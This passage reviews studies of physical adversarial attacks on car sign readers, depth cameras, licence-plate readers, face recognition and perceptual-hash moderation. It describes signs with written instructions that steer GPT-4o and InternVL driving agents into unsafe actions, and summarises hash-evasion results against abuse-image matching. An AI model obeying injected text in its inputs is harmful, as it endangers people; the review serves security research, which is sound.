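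A simple experiment with drivers could have tested Mobileye's claim about human readers, but neither company reported one. McAfee said that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but that does not establish what number they would have read at a glance. If most drivers would read 85, the misreading is not a weakness peculiar to machines. Even so, a driver who misread the sign would have good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street, whereas the cruise control applied the limit without any such check.

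Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a new 2021 car whose system recognised only speed limits. They altered one 40 km/h sign to hide it from the car and another to make the car misread it. The dashboard showed "40" after the car passed an ordinary sign, but not after it passed either altered one. The researchers did not name the car, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model. They made only one attempt with each sign, as Wang and colleagues later confirmed with them, so the results don't show how reliably the attacks work.

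### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues' study of commercial sign readers, presented at a security conference in 2025, was the first to compare attacks across several makes of car. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose three published hiding attacks, the only ones they knew of that had transferred between research models when printed and filmed. These were Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, an attack from a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues' attack.

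The team altered two types of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. It prepared each of three attacks on two public detectors, which gave six altered versions of each type. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. With six altered versions for each pairing, there were 30 combinations.

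The researchers drove each combination three times on the empty roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise even an unaltered one. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. These cars display a new speed limit only as they pass the sign. In the control runs, every car recognised every unaltered sign.

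Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The table compares this with the transfer rates between research models that the original papers reported.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
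| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 |

Both successful attacks made the same car miss a stop sign. It was the car that could recognise both stop signs and speed-limit signs. Each attack worked when the team prepared it on one of the public detectors but failed when they prepared it on the other. The car recognised all six altered speed-limit signs.

That car's stop-sign reader was easier to fool than most research models, since an attack that had transferred to other models only 18.9 per cent of the time worked in every run. The researchers suggest the maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or still be using an older model, but they could not check either explanation without access to the software.

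The fall from 51.6 to 6.67 per cent overstates the difference between research models and cars, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

The researchers also had to rebuild all three attacks, because none of the original teams had published its code. On the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better. Jia and colleagues' original attack had also hidden signs from four detectors it was not designed for, in 89.8 per cent of frames on average, but the rebuilt version managed only 35.7 per cent on a different set of six. The detectors and signs differed, which may explain much of the gap. Given that gap, the rebuilt attack's failure on all four cars is weak evidence about whether Jia and colleagues fooled theirs, but it does show that one success on one car was a poor guide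 to other cars.

### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the hiding attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues tested what the cars did after a sign disappeared. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a minute. On the car that kept stop signs, the symbol stayed on the dashboard until the car passed the spot. With speed limits, the symbol appeared as the car passed, although the sign was gone. An ordinary object tracker typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds, but these cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after driving past, which the researchers call spatial memorization. The fourth car no longer had its stop sign in memory after 20 seconds.

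Such memory favours appearing attacks over hiding attacks, because one brief detection can be enough to store a sign. However, it does not explain which attacks worked on the roof. The car without this memory recognised the stop sign despite all six attacks. The car that was fooled had the memory, so its camera must never have registered the sign during the approach. Differences between the makers' detectors probably mattered more in these runs, although memory may have defeated some attacks that worked for only part of an approach.

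### Measuring a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas, so that researchers without access to cars could estimate how well an attack would work against a system with memory. Suppose a car travelling at speed v can detect an unaltered sign from a distance d and needs to see it for a time t to remember it. The car covers v × t in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(v × t) intervals in which it could memorise the sign.

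Researchers usually measure an attack over a few stretches of road that do not match these intervals. If there are n stretches, each contains m/n intervals on average. Let f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ be the share of frames in which the attack succeeds on each stretch. The estimated success rates for a whole approach are

hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n).

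The hiding formula multiplies the success rates because the attack has to work in every interval. The appearing formula multiplies the failure rates to find the chance that the attack never works, then subtracts that from one.

If an approach has five intervals and an attack succeeds half the time in each, a frame count gives a success rate of 50 per cent for both hiding and appearing attacks. Over the whole approach, a hiding attack must succeed in every interval, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. An appearing attack needs to succeed in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent.

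The average can also conceal where an attack works. If an attack always succeeds on one half of the approach and never on the other, it again succeeds in 50 per cent of frames. Against a car that remembers what it has detected, a hiding attack with this pattern would never work, while an appearing attack would always work.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against the research detectors they were designed for. This white-box test used no production car. They averaged their estimate for the whole approach over three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

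| Hiding attack | Average share of frames | Lowest share on any 5-metre stretch | Estimate for a whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

An attack's success over a whole approach is limited mostly by the distances at which it works poorly. Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Against six other research detectors, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1 per cent of frames, while the estimate for the whole approach was 12.6 per cent.

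The new measure, which estimates success over a whole approach, can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the white-box test, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as their appearing attack, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 45.1 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for the appearing attack. Against the six other detectors, the whole-approach estimates were 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for appearing. A refinement to another appearing attack had raised its per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points, but raised its whole-approach estimate only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

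These estimates depend heavily on the memory time, and the researchers knew only that it was at most one second. At 30 mph, the formula predicts that Eykholt and colleagues' attack would succeed roughly 15 per cent of the time if the car needs a full second to remember a sign, but about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. The published 6.6 per cent is an average over such assumptions, so it is not an estimate for any particular car.

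The formulas also treat the intervals as independent. The roof tests suggest they are not, because every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times. If a pattern that fools a car's camera in one interval is likely to fool it in the next, multiplying the rates understates the success of hiding attacks and overstates the success of appearing attacks.

Neither formula covers a sign that the car misreads, such as McAfee's. An attack on a speed-limit sign has to work just before the car passes if later readings replace earlier ones, or at long range if the car keeps its first reading. Wang and colleagues left misread signs for later research.

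### What the roof tests leave open

The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look less dangerous than they would be in traffic. Suppose a car can see a sign from 30 metres and remembers it after half a second, and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of working in each half-second interval. At 5 mph the approach lasts about 27 intervals, and by the formula the attack has a 6 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout. At 35 mph it lasts about four intervals, and the chance rises to 67 per cent. These figures are illustrative and rely on the same independence assumption. Higher speeds would also blur the picture, which could help either the attack or the car.

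Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers said that testing one car took over two hours, because someone had to change the sign and drive back to the start each time. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely.

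They also tested only in bright sun, which may have favoured the hiding attacks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with a research detector, the hiding attack worked best on sunny days, and at night its success rate fell below 70 per cent on some parts of the approach. Their appearing attack worked best at night. The effect of lighting could differ from one pattern or camera to another.

The attacks in these tests were also limited, because the team relied entirely on transfer from public models and did not adjust its patterns to the cars. An attacker who had extracted a car's software, or had practised on the same model of car for weeks, might do better.

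Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the total sales of five brands, but had tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth. Models from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be well below their estimate.

Under their agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not say which model produced which result. They listed five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and said they had tested four of them. They reported the results to all four makers. Withholding the names protects the companies, but owners cannot find out whether theirs is the model that the attacks fooled, and other researchers cannot check whether its maker has fixed the problem.

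Finally, the tests measured what the dashboard displayed, not how a car would respond. A missing stop symbol is dangerous if the driver relies on it, or if the car uses the same detection to brake. The roof tests did not show that either happens. Map data also could not help in these tests, because no map would include a temporary sign on a roof. On a public road, a stored speed limit could correct a hidden or misread sign, as Mobileye argued in its reply to McAfee. But Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands with sign-reading cameras and found evidence of only one combining the camera with another source.

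Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the cars, although their formulas suggest that these are the greater danger. Some of the same researchers did so later. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 97 per cent success rate against the sign readers of two production cars from leading brands, in tests with two types of sign in different positions. On a research platform for driving software, the false signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks used for comparison never did.

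The 97 per cent result is consistent with cars retaining a false sign after a brief detection, but it does not prove that memory was the cause, because the attack was new and also had an average success rate of 83.3 per cent against research detectors. A fair comparison would test hiding and appearing attacks made by the same method on the same cars. The emergency stops occurred on the research platform, so it is unknown whether either production car would have braked.

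### Depth cameras and signs that give orders

Some recent work concerns parts of a vehicle other than sign classifiers, such as stereo cameras. A stereo camera estimates distance by taking two pictures from slightly different positions. Software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so if the software finds only half the true shift, it reports twice the true distance. Repeated shapes, such as the bars of a fence, can cause this error because several points look alike.

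Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this weakness in two commercial stereo cameras and in several depth-estimation programs. With one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving setting, half a second of interference was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

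*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle. They used a real vehicle, but at a controlled test site and with research software, so this was not a test of a car on sale. The software misjudged distance and did not mislabel anything, so it could have identified the vehicle ahead correctly and still braked. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that the same errors can occur without an attacker.

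One possible defence is to check the distance with another method, such as lidar, which uses laser light. *DepthVanish* (2025), which also describes attacks on stereo depth models, suggests that combining methods can weaken an attack aimed at any one of them. Such combinations need testing too, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their attack on one that combines stereo with lidar. They found that leading defences did not work against their attack, and they modified the depth software to detect ambiguous matches and suppress the resulting errors.

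Signs raise a different problem for vehicles that use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in words. Such a model can read a sign correctly and then follow it when it should not. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs carrying plainly readable instructions, using GPT-4o and InternVL in a research system that chooses a driving action from road scenes.

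On pictures not used to prepare the signs, GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted in 81.9 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent without a sign. InternVL made the wrong choice fairly often even without a sign, in 33.1 per cent of cases. The sign raised this to 51.3 per cent, an increase of about 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading.

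They repeated the test with printed signs and a small robotic vehicle facing an obstacle. The correct command was to stop.

| Model | Wrongly ordered to proceed, no sign | With a sign on the obstacle | With a sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward but still generated a command to proceed, with the explanation that the sign suggested this was safe. The model recognised the obstacle and read the sign correctly but wrongly relied on the text, so a better sign classifier would not prevent this error. The comparison images contained no sign, so the experiment does not show how often a harmless sign would have changed the command. The researchers used general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, and they did not test a production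 car.

Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle should check whether a written instruction is appropriate to its situation. A vehicle that ignored all written instructions would also ignore a road worker holding up a sign.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) is still further from image classification, because it attacks the driving model through text input rather than through the camera. Changing the navigation commands given to Alpamayo 1.5, a model that explains its reasoning as it plans a route, had the intended effect in 38 to 44 per cent of attempts in several settings. In those successful attacks, the collision rate differed from normal by less than 1.5 percentage points.

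## Tests of licence-plate readers and face recognition

Researchers can rent a car to test it, but they cannot easily get access to a police camera network. The most detailed recent test of an attack on a licence-plate reader therefore used software that anyone can download. Face recognition is easier to test because several companies sell face matching as an online service.

### A printed border around a licence plate

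Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested whether a printed border around a plate could mislead fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader. The border is an adversarial patch that leaves the whole plate visible. The attack was white-box, and the researchers designed it for one car, one plate and this reader. One version was meant to prevent a correct reading, and the other to make the software report a particular false plate that differed from the real one by two characters.

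The researchers photographed the car with a phone from 5 to 50 feet (1.5 to 15 metres) away and up to 20 feet to either side. They did this in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights, and at night with a flash. They also photographed it from a drone in full sun, at heights of up to 3.5 metres. For comparison, they took the same pictures without a border.

The first version reduced correct readings by 60.0 per cent in full sun and by 49.2 per cent across all the photographs. These are relative reductions, so if the software read 50 plates in 100 correctly without the border, a 60 per cent reduction would leave 20. The second version worked best at dusk, when the software reported the false plate 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.8 per cent overall.

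The first version had the opposite effect in pictures taken at night with a flash. Correct readings rose by 35 per cent, and the reader failed to find the plate 44.3 per cent less often. A licence plate reflects light strongly back towards its source, so the characters were already easy to read. The researchers think the software's main difficulty in these pictures was finding the plate, and that the border helped it do so. Many roadside cameras light plates themselves at night, so flash pictures may be closer to real use than phone pictures taken under a street lamp, but these cameras usually use infrared light, which the study did not test.

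The camera's angle made little difference. Distance mattered more, but the reader missed many distant plates even without the border, so the researchers switched to a larger version of the detector for the phone pictures. The border lowered the larger version's confidence by 14.2 per cent on average, compared with 20.5 per cent for the smaller version it was designed for. This is some evidence that the attack transfers, but only between two closely related models.

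The study did not test a plain border for comparison, just as the test of printed spectacle frames did not include plain frames. Part of the drop in correct readings may therefore come from having any border around the plate, as ordinary plate holders sometimes confuse commercial readers too. A plain border would not explain why the reader returned the chosen false plate.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy also examined whether an attacker would need much skill. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all their code, and the attack cost less than $100. However, it required the licence-plate reader's model weights, which an outsider would not normally have for a commercial product. The researchers chose not to try the attack on commercial systems or release their software because they did not want to enable real harm.

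They argue that the border is legal in Texas because it lies entirely outside the plate, and so is not one of the coverings, stickers or insignia that state law restricts. They cite one ruling that a plate frame is not an insignia, and two that a frame can be illegal if it covers the lettering. Those cases concerned frames, not patterns designed to defeat a reader, so a court might see the border differently. The argument also applies only to Texas.

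### From one reader to a camera network

Most attacks that had worked on research sign readers failed on production cars. A plate border could fail on a commercial reader for the same reason, since the commercial model may have a different design and different training pictures. The attack could still transfer, especially if a company builds its product from public components, but this study does not estimate how likely this is.

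Flock's system also stores a vehicle's make, body type and colour, along with details such as stickers, roof racks and toolboxes, according to *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026) on the company's website. Investigators can search for these when a plate is covered or missing. A company presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) also describes finding vehicles that seem to be travelling together. A border that makes the software misread the plate doesn't change any of these details, and it might make the car easier to find, as an unusual bumper sticker would.

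These descriptions come from the vendor and do not show how well such searches work. A search for a white saloon may return hundreds of cars, and someone must already be looking for that car. A border could still prevent an automatic alert that depends on the plate number, although according to a Flock Safety product sheet, some alerts can also be based on a vehicle's other features.

A driver who wants to cross a city unrecorded must also evade every camera on the route, so the success rate per photograph is a poor guide to whether the driver will manage it. Suppose a reader normally gets 90 per cent of plates right and the border reduces this by 60 per cent, to 36 per cent. If the car passes five cameras and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because cameras of the same type in the same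 light would tend to fail together.

The software can also change. Flock reads plates on its own servers, and Flock Safety's *Vehicle Fingerprint Technology* promises customers continuing hardware and software improvements. An update could make a border useless or, occasionally, more effective, and the driver would have no way to know.

### Altering photographs before posting them

A driver with a printed border wants to fool a camera as it takes the picture. Someone who posts photographs online may instead worry that a company will collect them and use them to identify that person in a later picture taken by a stranger, a shop or the police. That person can alter the posted photographs but not the later picture.

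Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) developed *Fawkes*, a tool that alters a person's photographs with changes too small to notice, which they call cloaks. A model trained on cloaked photographs should learn the wrong features for that person and fail to recognise them in ordinary ones. They reported more than 95 per cent protection, however the model was trained. Their tests included commercial services, which they trained on cloaked photographs before submitting ordinary ones.

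In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found Fawkes ineffective in every experiment. They released a competing tool as a website and described it as the first to work against commercial face-recognition services. Their disagreement with the Fawkes team may partly reflect different kinds of recogniser. The Fawkes team considered a classifier retrained on labelled pictures of each user, whereas a large search system usually compares a new face with stored ones without retraining for each person.

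In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity played the user, and the tool altered every picture that the user had supposedly posted. The recogniser then tried to identify that person in unaltered pictures by finding the most similar stored face. Both tools worked against one older recogniser, which was wrong 8 per cent of the time for unprotected people and 55 to 77 per cent of the time for protected ones.

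The researchers then trained that recogniser to resist the tools. They ran other people's pictures through Fawkes and LowKey and taught the model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. After this training, the recogniser made no more errors on protected users than on the average user. The researchers also built a detector that found 99.8 per cent of altered pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were in fact altered. A company could use it to discard altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones.

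A company could also do nothing and wait for better models. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it substantially fooled only the recogniser it had been designed against. An updated version released that April fooled its new target every time and worked against several other models, but it failed against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace and failed only against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces. They knew of no face-recognition system built on CLIP, so their evidence against LowKey is weaker than that against Fawkes.

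### Why stored photographs rule out an arms race

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that protecting posted photographs from face recognition is not an arms race, because users cannot respond to a new model by changing pictures a company has already copied. The company can try every later model on those pictures, and only one has to work. A better protection tool covers only new pictures, which the company can ignore because faces change slowly enough for the old ones to remain useful.

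They tested part of this argument by altering half of a user's pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second. One recogniser was wrong every time when the second version had altered all the pictures, but only 6 per cent of the time with the mixture. Even one unaltered picture could greatly reduce the protection, and many people already have unaltered pictures online.

The argument depends on the company keeping the pictures, better models appearing, and the company choosing to use them. The researchers showed that the company would not have to give up its most accurate model to identify the few people who use such tools. It could run that model first and use the more resistant but less accurate one only when the first was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary pictures.

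A more serious objection is that some people need protection only for a short time. A photograph that resists matching for a year might help someone in danger now, although they could not tell when the protection ended. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, because better tools will not protect them. A law requiring companies to delete collected photographs would directly remove the companies' advantage.

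With printed glasses or a plate border, the operator instead installs a system first, and the attacker can then adapt to it. A camera network that stores its images regains some of the advantage because it could reread old images with updated software. Flock deletes its records after 30 days by default, which limits how long it could reread them.

### Recent tests on commercial face recognition

Many newer tools try to make an altered photograph match somebody else. *Adv-CPG* (2025) tested 100 photographs from each of two collections and reports average similarity to the chosen stranger of about 77.5 out of 100 on the commercial service Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Face++ and Tencent. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports consistently high scores on Face++ and Aliyun.

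These results are weak evidence of privacy. An average score does not show how often a service would have declared a match with the stranger, or whether the picture still matches the person in it, which is possible even when it resembles someone else.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that laboratory tests often shrink the whole photograph, whereas a deployed system normally finds the face, rotates it to a standard position and crops it before comparing it with others. Of 13 published methods, only one had an evaluation that detected and aligned the face itself. The researchers then scored the same altered photographs both ways, counting an attack as successful when the software no longer matched a photograph to its original.

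| Recognisers and preparation of the photograph | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, whole photograph | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Four older models, face aligned and cropped | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| Three newer models, whole photograph | 40.9% | 75.5% |
| Three newer models, face aligned and cropped | 1.9% | 35.1% |

Both attacks were less effective against the newer models, which fits Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' prediction that protection weakens as recognisers improve. The newer models differ in other ways, such as their training data, so age may not be the only reason.

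Results on commercial services were closer to those of the realistic test than to those of the laboratory test. On Face++, the standard attack scored 13.1 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent in the laboratory test and 13.0 per cent in the realistic test with aligned faces. On Amazon Rekognition, one laboratory score of 100 per cent fell to 18 per cent, and another fell from 72 per cent to 8 per cent. Part of each gap may come from attacking an unfamiliar recogniser, as well as from how the service prepares the picture.

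For four sets of altered photographs, the usual test overstated protection on Face++ by a factor of 1.11 to 5.5. For TIP-IM, the only method whose designers had aligned the faces, the usual test understated protection, giving 17.8 per cent compared with 42.9 per cent in the realistic test. The best set of photographs avoided a match 83.9 per cent of the time on the three newer recognition models, even with aligned faces.

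Another problem is the threshold, the similarity score above which two faces count as a match. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, which should have matched about 1 per cent of pairs of different people. On whole photographs they matched 2.3 to 5.4 per cent, which makes impersonation look easier than it is. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold for the tool AMT-GAN, its impersonation success rate fell from 30.2 to 14.1 per cent. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025) had listed AMT-GAN among the methods that work against commercial services.

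### Security gap or privacy measure

Parlayıcı and colleagues count an unmatched face as successful protection, while Kalidasu and Ganapathy count an unread plate as a successful attack. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the security convention and call the user the "attacker" and the company the "defender", although they point out that the company aims to breach the user's privacy.

A missed plate or face is a security gap for police. Nguyen and colleagues call physical attacks a "severe threat" to surveillance systems, and Flock Safety says that criminals already exploit readers that rely on plate text. In CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, Pat Yoes, president of the National Fraternal Order of Police, called plate readers "extraordinarily important" when there is an immediate threat to life, such as an abduction.

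The same failure can protect the privacy of the people being watched. Plate readers record every passing driver, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) notes that no specific federal framework governs how police use them. The Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* reports that no federal appeals court has decided whether searching a plate database counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. CBS News found two incidents in Kansas in which officers used plate readers to stalk former partners. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 200 cases of misuse, including wrongful stops as well as stalking.

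A success rate cannot settle this disagreement, because a plate border that hides someone from a stalker with database access would also hide a kidnapper. Impersonation is harder to defend as a privacy measure than preventing a reading, because it can affect other people. An unread plate removes only the driver's own record, but a false reading can place another motorist at a scene, and a photograph altered to resemble a stranger could direct suspicion at that stranger.

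### Wrongful stops from ordinary misreadings

Police have also stopped innocent drivers when nobody was attacking the plate reader. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) counts 27 wrongful stops and similar cases since 2018, and the accompanying list has since grown to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before discovering the mistake. The list mentions no adversarial patterns.

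Often the camera misread one character. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Española, New Mexico, a camera read a 2 as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old girl whose older sister was driving, according to a lawsuit that CBS News describes. The digital-rights group EFF reports that when a reader mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate, no officer checked the alert before acting on it.

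Machine errors account for only about a third of the 27 cases. In the others, officers entered the wrong information or misinterpreted correct data. According to the account that Schneier quotes, police stopped the motoring journalist in Minnesota because the hotlist had an incomplete entry for a different plate, 34 03 DTM, and the camera software missed the small number on the journalist's own plate, so the two matched. In San Diego, police had no plate number and searched for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance. They arrested three people in the wrong car, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail. The visual features that help a network find a car with an unreadable plate can therefore also lead police to the wrong car.

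The best figures on false alerts come from the police department in Roseville, California, which found that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or wanted vehicles (71 per cent) were misreadings. Flock, which supplied the cameras, blamed older equipment and cameras mounted higher and farther from the traffic than it recommends. It said performance had improved significantly, but the police disputed this, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*.

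A camera can read most plates correctly even if 71 per cent of its alerts are wrong, because very few passing cars are wanted. Flock claims to read more than 96 per cent of plates correctly. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the camera reads exactly 96 per cent of plates correctly. It would produce 96 correct alerts and about 40,000 misreadings. If one misreading in 170 matched a plate on the hotlist, there would be about 235 false alerts, or 71 per cent of the total. This illustration shows why the 71 per cent, a share of alerts, cannot be compared with the border's 60 per cent reduction in correct readings.

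The Roseville police say that none of the misreadings led to a stop or arrest. Their rules require a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the hotlist entry and confirm with the listing agency that the vehicle is still wanted. An officer must then check the actual plate before stopping the car. These checks would also catch a misreading caused by a printed border. In 2018, police held Brian Hofer at gunpoint because his rental car was still on the hotlist after being recovered. Comparing plates would not have prevented this, but a call to the agency might have.

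Public evidence suggests that ordinary errors have done far more harm than adversarial borders. The comparison is incomplete because people who are wrongly stopped can complain, while nobody counts the cars that plate readers miss.

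## Tests of image matching and safety classifiers in content moderation

Online platforms screen uploads with image matching and safety classifiers. Image matching compares an upload's perceptual hash with those of known illegal pictures. People have already reviewed the known pictures, so a correct match establishes what the upload shows. Safety classifiers score new pictures, but these scores are predictions that a person may need to check.

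Recent research has concentrated on three image-matching programs. According to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), hundreds of technology companies use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, to find known child sexual abuse material. Meta released PDQ in 2019. Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to scan users' photographs, but withdrew the plan after public criticism.

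### Why tolerance allows errors in both directions

A matching program flags an upload x if, for at least one listed picture r,

d(h(x), h(r)) ≤ T.

Here h computes a picture's hash, d measures the distance between two hashes, and the threshold T is the largest distance that still counts as a match. T usually has to be above zero because resizing or compressing a picture tends to change its hash a little.

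People can exploit this tolerance to cause errors. The program compares only hashes, so it can miss an altered copy that looks the same to a person but has a hash beyond the threshold. False matches are also possible because a hash is much shorter than a picture (96 bits for NeuralHash, 256 for PDQ and 1,152 for PhotoDNA), so many different pictures must share the same or similar hashes.

Raising the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* points out that missed matches let abuse material keep circulating and make it harder for police to find the people who produce it, while false matches harm innocent users.

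### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, reported that they could make matching software miss more than 99.9 per cent of the pictures they tried while preserving their content. They tested five common hash functions, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and found "notable robustness". They argued that earlier critics had ignored the limits a real attacker would face.

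Both studies used black-box attacks, in which the attacker submits a picture, receives its hash and tries again. They differed in almost everything else.

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed per picture | No limit | A few thousand |
| Change to the picture | The smallest that works | Must stay under a fixed limit |
| What counts as a missed match | The hash passes a threshold the attacker knows | The hash differs about as much as those of unrelated pictures |
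| Pictures missed | Over 99.9% | Up to 92% (PhotoDNA), 28% (NeuralHash), 1% (PDQ) |

PDQ is the only program that both teams tested, and the number of attempts seems to explain most of the difference between their PDQ results. Madden and colleagues quote an earlier result of 73 per cent on PDQ, from a test that set the same limits on picture change and hash difference but allowed up to several million attempts per picture.

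The realistic number of attempts depends on where the matching takes place. Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, in which software on a user's phone checks a picture before a messaging app encrypts it. An attacker who controls the phone can run that software as often as they like without the provider noticing. On a platform's server, each attempt is an upload that the provider can log, and the uploader normally learns only whether the picture got through, not its hash. Even the limits that Madden and colleagues set may therefore allow more than an attacker could do against a server.

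However, their results do not support their conclusion about PhotoDNA. The best attack made it miss 92 of 100 test pictures while staying within all three limits. Their definition of a missed match may also be too strict for some platforms, because a platform with a tighter threshold could miss pictures that they counted as matches.

All three programs were more resistant to deliberate false matches, and every attempt to create one failed. An earlier study reported success rates of 83 per cent on PhotoDNA and 100 per cent on PDQ, but it accepted a looser match and larger changes to the picture.

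Madden and colleagues also proposed a defence that randomly flips some bits of each hash, so an attacker learns less from each attempt. Flipping a tenth of the bits reduced the best result against PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent, and against NeuralHash from 28 to 2 per cent. But the flips would move the hashes of ordinary copies away from the listed ones, so a platform might have to raise its threshold and accept more false matches.

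Jain and colleagues estimated that if a large messaging service raised the matching threshold enough to make their attack difficult, it would probably flag more than one billion pictures a day.

### PhotoDNA once its design is known

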